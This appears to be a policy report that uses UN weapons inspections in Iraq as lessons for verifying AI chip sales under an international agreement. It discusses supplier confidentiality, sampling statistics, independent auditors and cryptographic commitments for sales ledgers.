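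Inspectors also approached companies directly, sometimes with help from their governments and sometimes without. They asked what each company had sold and to whom, and comparing the answers with other evidence often exposed middlemen. Even a company that had sold nothing could help. One potential supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order anthrax strains suitable for weapons, which Iraq denied.

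The rest of the evidence was in Iraq. Labels and serial numbers identified manufacturers, and markings on crates often contained a code for the end user. Inspectors searched ministries and companies, and interviewed everyone from senior managers to truck drivers. They also examined accounts at Iraqi banks, where codes on letters of credit showed which organisation had paid.

Suppliers' data also helped inspectors find dozens of pieces of undeclared chemical equipment. A former supplier of missiles told them how many it had sold and gave the serial numbers. By April 1995 UNSCOM believed it had accounted for all 819 Scud-B missiles that Iraq had imported. It later found that Iraq had destroyed 83 missiles by itself in 1991, not the 89 it had claimed. Iraq had inflated the figure to hide that it was making its own engines. A state could similarly overstate how many chips it had scrapped.

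### What did the resolutions require?

The Security Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding measures. Resolution 687 (1991) required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction, and resolution 707 required full, final and complete disclosure of its weapons programmes. Iraq therefore had to reveal its past purchases.

UNSCOM's reports describe its questions to supplier countries' governments as requests, and the years it spent waiting for answers suggest that it could do little when a government ignored a request. UNSCOM's letters to companies were presumably only requests too.

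The rules for new sales were stricter. From 1996, Iraq and the exporting government each had to notify the UN of shipments of goods with both civilian and weapons uses. UNSCOM expected no more than 2,000 shipments a year. Customs experts and inspectors would check goods and paperwork on arrival and make surprise visits to entry points. UNSCOM recognised that the notifications were commercially sensitive and made the security of its database a priority.

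Resellers weakened this system. Inspectors found that Iraqi sites had bought foreign goods from private traders inside Iraq without any notification, a practice Iraq called buying from the "local market". After the inspectors left in December 1998, exporting governments kept sending notifications, but Iraq stopped. Over the next four years, Iraq imported at least 380 missile engines through trading companies, in breach of the Council's prohibitions.

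UNMOVIC concluded that inspectors needed export controls in every supplier country, notifications of exports and imports, and visits to check where the goods had gone. A chip agreement that relied only on reports from large sellers would lack some of these measures.

### Why did inspectors keep suppliers' names secret?

Rolf Ekeus, who headed UNSCOM until 1997, decided not to name Iraq's foreign suppliers publicly so that they would keep cooperating (*Los Angeles Times' Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful*). UNMOVIC reports that governments handed over their most sensitive information only after they were satisfied that inspectors could protect it.

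Ekeus also gave a more political reason. He said that if UNSCOM had exposed a major company in a western European country, that country's government "would never forgive us", according to an article archived by CASI, a group that campaigned against the sanctions on Iraq.

Ewen Buchanan of the UN inspection office asked whether a company should be held responsible if it thought it was selling a fermenter to a brewer and the machine ended up in a weapons programme.

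UNMOVIC continued the practice of withholding suppliers' names until the end. It deliberately left the names of supplier countries, companies and individuals out of *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, a chapter in its history of the programmes.

Some suppliers' names became public despite the secrecy. A UN source told The Independent that inspectors had found barrels of Oxoid's product "all over the place". A 1999 UN report accidentally revealed that Iraq had bought anthrax and other germs from the American Type Culture Collection, a biological supply firm in Maryland. Iraq had also ordered strains from the Pasteur Institute in Paris.

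### The dispute over the 2002 declaration

In December 2002, as the United States threatened war, Iraq gave the UN a new 11,807-page declaration that named foreign suppliers. The five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) received the full text. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, planned to remove the suppliers' names, along with instructions for making weapons, before the ten elected members saw it.

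Blix argued that if inspectors published the names, "they would never get another foreign supplier to give them any information". The Los Angeles Times reported that members of the Council also wanted the names withheld because they feared embarrassment for their countries' companies and suspected that Iraq might have named prestigious firms on purpose.

The five governments that saw the suppliers' names may have had the most to hide. Susan Wright, a researcher at the University of Michigan, told Dawn that all five were probably on the list.

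Andreas Zumach, a German journalist, alleged that the United States had broken an agreement in the Council and pressured Colombia, which held the presidency, to get the UN's only copy of the full declaration. The United States then made copies for the other four permanent members, he told Democracy Now! (2002). By then the companies' names had leaked. *Leaked Report Says German and US Firms Supplied Arms to Saddam* (Paterson, 2002) cites a German newspaper's report that the declaration listed 150 foreign companies, including American, British, German and French ones.

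### Did secrecy protect companies that broke the law?

Because of the secrecy about suppliers, the public could not find out which companies had armed Iraq or whether their governments had punished them. Most of the declared deals were legal at the time, but some suppliers had known what Iraq would do with their goods. The secrecy also meant that governments did not have to explain why they had allowed the exports.

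Prosecutors could still receive a supplier's name that was withheld from the public. In April 1995 a British minister, David Davis, declined to discuss companies that UNSCOM had identified. He told Parliament that officials would investigate any information about potential offences and that, if substantiated, it would be a matter for the courts (Hansard (1995)). This compromise is reasonable if the government wants to prosecute, but it works badly if ministers approved the sale or if a trial would embarrass them.

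Blix's prediction that naming suppliers would end all cooperation was probably too strong. UNMOVIC later listed suppliers among its sources of new information since early 1999, even though some suppliers' names had leaked that year. But an accidental leak of a few names alarms companies much less than a policy of publishing all of them. The evidence that governments held back sensitive data until they trusted the inspectors supports Blix's broader point.

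A chip agreement could keep the identities of legitimate buyers and sellers confidential while requiring inspectors to report suspected crimes to the seller's government. If that government was itself involved, inspectors would need somewhere else to send the evidence.

### What would be different for chips?

Iraq had just lost a war, and it faced sanctions and the threat of more force. In *Observations and Lessons Learned*, UNMOVIC's inspectors caution that many of their lessons may not apply elsewhere, and that their power to go anywhere at any time is unlikely to be a model for future inspections. In Smithson's *Annotation for Germ Gambits*, two former UNSCOM inspectors considered it very unlikely that an ordinary arms-control agreement would involve such frequent challenge inspections or the use of force.

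The Security Council could not impose similar inspections on the United States or China, because each can veto its resolutions. Both would have to agree to the rules.

The suppliers' home states mostly wanted the inspections of Iraq to succeed, even if some preferred to hide their own part in arming the country. Under a chip agreement, the United States would have a conflict of interest, because it would be both Nvidia's home state and a state under inspection. China would have the same conflict over Huawei.

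Iraq's suppliers also had less business to lose than chipmakers would. Most of the sales that interested inspectors were several years old, and UN sanctions had since stopped most trade with Iraq. A chipmaker would be reporting on current customers, some of which might soon place another order worth billions of dollars.

Chipmakers would probably also worry about who employed the inspectors. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and paid their salaries, which led many people to believe the United States had too much influence over it. UNMOVIC hired nearly all its staff directly to avoid this problem. Nvidia would have similar doubts about showing its orders to an inspector paid by the Chinese government.

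## Can records be checked without revealing every customer?

Inspectors can test a sales ledger without reading all of it, so most of a chipmaker's customers can stay secret. There are at least five ways to do this, and a dishonest seller could defeat any of them if inspectors used it alone:

| Method | What the inspector learns | What stays hidden | How a seller could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| National totals | How many chips went to each country | Buyers and individual orders | Report a false total |
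| Random spot checks | Full details of the chosen sales | All other sales | Forge papers for false entries, or leave sales out |
| Reading records on the seller's premises | Whatever the inspector has time to read | Little, but the inspector takes no copies | Prepare a false ledger for the visit |
| An accredited auditor | Only the discrepancies | Every sale that matches the declaration | Deceive or bribe the auditor |
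| Cryptographic commitments | The entries that the seller opens, and proof that nobody has altered them | All unopened entries | Put false entries in the ledger at the start |

Letting inspectors read records on the seller's premises has the most precedent. OPCW inspectors can read customer lists at chemical plants, and American audit inspectors accepted view-only access to some files in China. But inspectors can easily remember what they read, such as a certain cloud company's order for 40,000 chips. And without a copy, they cannot tell on their next visit whether the seller has changed the records.

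### When a total identifies a customer

A total hides individual customers only if it combines many of them and none is much larger than the rest. AI chips have a few very large buyers. Nvidia groups its sales to public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies as "Hyperscale". This small group accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Hyperscale revenue was $48.7 billion in the previous quarter, according to Nvidia's *Q227 Revenue by Market Platform Slides*.

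Suppose an inspectorate publishes the number of AI chips delivered to a country each quarter, and the figure jumps from 10,000 to 60,000 just as a cloud company opens a data centre there. Anyone who follows the news can guess that the company bought about 50,000 chips. A rival that bought 4,000 chips itself, and knows that the smaller buyers never take more than 6,000 in total, can work out that the company bought at least 50,000.

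The inspectorate could withhold the figure for that quarter, but if it published the other three quarters and the annual total, anyone could recover the missing number by subtraction. It could also combine several countries' figures, but then no one could use the total to check any one country's declaration. The best option is probably to give inspectors exact national totals in confidence and publish only an annual world total.

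Outsiders already know roughly who owns most AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Rivals might therefore learn little from a leak of how many chips a large cloud company owns, but they could learn more from a leak of its undelivered orders.

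### How many sales must inspectors check?

In a spot check, inspectors choose sales at random and test each one against other evidence, such as the carrier's delivery receipt, the buyer's records or a visit to the data centre. If a ledger lists 20,000 sales and 400 of them (2%) are false, each sale chosen has a 98% chance of being honest. The chance that 150 chosen sales are all honest is roughly 0.98 to the power of 150, or just under 5%. A sample of 150 therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one false entry, and the other 19,850 sales stay secret.

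Rarer cheating takes far more work to find:

| False entries among 20,000 | Share of the ledger | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2% | About 150 |
| 100 | 0.5% | About 590 |
| 20 | 0.1% | About 2,800 |
| 1 | 0.005% | 19,000 |

The number of sales inspectors need to check depends much more on the share of false entries than on the length of the ledger. If 2% of a ledger of 200,000 sales were false, a random sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false entry.

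These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a false entry when they check it. If they accepted forged papers half the time, they would need about 300 checks instead of 150 in the first case. But finding even one forgery would justify reading much more of the ledger.

### Why large sales need more checks

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes random audits of a chip register, arguing that inspectors would not have to audit every chip or seller because a data centre that can train a frontier model needs a lot of chips. Random audits work if the chips arrive through many small sales. But if a single false entry hides 20,000 chips, a random sample of 150 from 20,000 sales has less than a 1% chance of including it.

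Financial auditors have the same problem with large transactions. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, auditors should individually examine any item that is too risky to leave to sampling, such as one big enough to distort the accounts by itself. They can then sort the rest into groups of similar items, for instance by value, and sample each group.

Suppose 200 of the 20,000 sales are for more than 50 chips each. Inspectors could check all 200, plus a random 150 of the smaller sales. A seller who wanted to hide 20,000 chips among the smaller sales would now need at least 400 false entries, and the sample would include at least one of them with about 95% probability. Inspectors would read only 350 entries, but these would include every large customer. Sampling therefore mainly protects the privacy of small buyers and gives little protection to the big cloud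 companies, which have the most valuable secrets.

Inspectors could also sample individual chips instead of sales. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a directory of who owns each AI chip, partly so that inspectors can sample from it. If they picked serial numbers at random, each pick would be 20,000 times as likely to come from a sale of 20,000 chips as from a sale of one.

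### Finding sales that are not in the ledger

A sample from a ledger cannot include a sale that the seller left out. The PCAOB standard makes this point about company accounts and advises auditors to start from a source that would contain the missing items. To find unrecorded sales, for example, they can sample shipping documents and look for each shipment in the ledger.

For chips, the best sources for checking the designer's records are its suppliers. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins AI chips to their memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain. If TSMC packaged one million chips for Nvidia in a year, and Nvidia could account for only 970,000 as sold, in stock or scrapped, inspectors would know that 30,000 were missing, but not who had them.

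Inspectors would compare a reseller's ledger with its suppliers' deliveries, because production totals don't show whether the reseller is honest. If distributors had sent it 5,000 chips and it recorded 3,000 sold and 500 in stock, it would have to explain the other 1,500.

An auditor could also check the seller's bank account for payments with no matching sale in the ledger, which may reveal sales the seller didn't record. A careful smuggler would evade this check by having the buyer pay a different company, perhaps in another country.

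The outside totals could also be false. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) discusses how a state could declare its chip factories but under-report their output, and suggests installing instruments on the machines to measure what they produce. Employees might also report a hidden sale. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes fairly simple to set up, but expect their success to depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

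### How reliable are documents and auditors?

In September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald rated ten methods of verifying exports of AI chips. Three of them bear directly on sales records:

| Method | Effectiveness | What the rating means |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a random sample of chips through their documents | Low | A moderately resourced opponent can defeat it alone |
| Having auditors review a seller's checks on its customers | Medium | It gives meaningful assurance, but a sophisticated opponent can evade it |
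| Visiting the data centre | High | Even well-resourced, state-linked opponents would find it difficult to evade |

The ratings are based on the two researchers' judgement, not tests, but the low rating for documents is still a reason for caution about the sampling figures above. If inspectors checked 150 sales only on paper, they might just confirm that a forger had kept the documents consistent. Inspectors should follow up at least some of the sampled sales with a visit.

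Another weakness of reviewing customer checks is that sellers themselves would report which customers had bought enough chips to need a review. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using software to compare these reports with export licences and shipping records, and to flag any large customer the sellers had left out.

No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet. Grunewald describes one for US export controls in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. BIS would accredit private firms and approve their audit plans. Importers of certain goods would have to hire one of these firms to inspect sites at random and report any evidence of a violation to BIS.

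Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visited large sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the cost of the chips. BIS now carries out about 1,500 end-use checks a year on all kinds of goods and has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

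For an international agreement, the auditor could read both the seller's ledger and the state's declaration and report only the differences. International inspectors might learn that sellers had delivered 5,000 chips to a site where the state had declared only 3,500, but nothing about sites where the numbers matched.

If the auditor reports no problems, everything may have matched, or the auditor may have missed or concealed a problem. An auditor whom the importer hires and pays has a reason not to check too carefully. An international body could reduce this risk by choosing and paying the auditor itself, having a second firm repeat some of the work, and planting a few errors in the records to see whether the auditor reports them. It would still have to find firms that both the United States and China trusted.

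### How cryptographic commitments work

A cryptographic commitment lets a company lock in its records now and reveal individual entries later. It relies on a hash function, a public calculation that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the text or find two texts with the same code.

Nvidia could use commitments for its sales as follows:

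1. It writes a separate entry for each sale, giving the buyer, model, quantity, address and date.
2. It adds a long random value to each entry and keeps the value secret. Without it, a rival could hash guesses such as "Meta, 40,000 chips, March" until one matched.
3. It hashes each entry together with its random value and deposits the hashes with the inspectors, who cannot read the sales from them.
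4. The inspectors later choose some entries.
5. Nvidia opens each chosen entry by giving them its text and random value. They hash these themselves and compare the result with the deposited hash.
6. They test the entry against delivery papers, payments or a visit.

If Nvidia had changed 40,000 chips to 4,000 after depositing the hashes, the codes in step 5 would not match. But if it had written 4,000 at the start, they would match. Inspectors still need step 6 because a commitment proves only that nobody has altered an entry since the deposit, not that the entry was ever true.

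Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed an escrow system with North Korea in mind. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites, but North Korea feared it would serve as a list of targets. Under their plan, North Korea would commit to the whole list at once, then reveal it site by site as negotiations advanced.

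It could deposit a single hash for the whole declaration instead of one for every site. It would hash the entries' hashes in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until only one hash remained. This structure is called a Merkle tree. For a ledger of 20,000 sales, Nvidia could deposit one hash and later open any sale by supplying the entry, its random value and the 15 other hashes that connect it to the deposited one.

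The design also helps detect omissions. Philippe and colleagues divide the map of North Korea into 151,200 points and give each one a fixed place in the tree, although they expect only 100 to 200 sites. If American intelligence suspected a particular spot, North Korea could open that spot's entry and prove whether it had declared a site there, without revealing any other entries.

A chipmaker could arrange its tree by serial number in the same way. An inspector who found an unexpected chip in a warehouse could ask the chipmaker to open the entry for that chip. A blank entry would show that the chipmaker had left out the sale. This works only once somebody has found the chip, but a chipmaker that left out any sale would face a lasting risk of being caught.

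Entries can also be disclosed in stages. In the North Korean example, a site's location and type come first, and a second hash hides the number of warheads until shortly before an inspection. A chip entry could reveal the country and quantity first, and the buyer's name only if those figures were inconsistent.

Hash functions sometimes fail. Researchers have produced two different files with the same code under SHA-1, an older function, and a company able to do this could swap one version of a sale record for another. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions so that the system stays secure as long as at least one of them does. The United States and China could each supply a function it trusted.

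Similar ideas go back to 1990, when Richard Garwin, an American physicist, proposed commitments for declaring NATO and Soviet forces in Europe, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025). More recent work adds two features that would be useful for chips:

- **Public random numbers.** UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests using them to select which empty missile silos a state must show. If a public number published after the deposit selected the chip sales, Nvidia could not predict the choice, and an inspector could not go looking for a particular company's orders.
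- **Zero-knowledge proofs.** These prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. Perry and Zhukov combine them with commitments to show that a state's warheads stay within treaty limits. Nvidia might similarly prove that its hashed sales to Malaysia add up to 100,000 chips without opening any of them. The total would still be wrong if the entries were false.

### Which legal obstacle does each method ease?

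Each method helps with some of the legal obstacles to sharing customer records and leaves others in place:

| Method | Obstacle it eases most | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| National totals | Confidentiality clauses that protect customers' names, and data-protection law | A total may still identify a large buyer or expose a dominant seller's figures to rivals |
| Random spot checks | Data-protection law and constitutional limits on searches, because inspectors see few entries | Large customers appear in nearly every check |
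| Reading on the premises | Trade-secret concerns, and perhaps blocking statutes, because the records stay in the country | A blocking statute may treat reading as disclosure |
| An accredited auditor | Limits on jurisdiction, if the auditor works under local law, and antitrust risk, because rivals see nothing | The auditor still needs a legal right to read the ledger |
| Cryptographic commitments | Trade-secret concerns, because a thief would find only hashes | Opening an entry reveals it |

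Confidentiality clauses are the hardest of these obstacles to avoid by technical means, because showing an inspector or auditor even one customer's order counts as disclosure. An independent office could at least confirm that each request for records followed the agreed rules, as Europol does for payment data.

Hashing people's names would not take them outside the GDPR either, so sellers should leave them out of the entries.

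Depositing hashes of sales records would probably not breach confidentiality clauses, because a properly made hash reveals nothing about the customer. Chipmakers could therefore start depositing them before any agreement exists. If governments reached an agreement years later, inspectors could check the old records against the hashes to confirm that nobody had changed them since.
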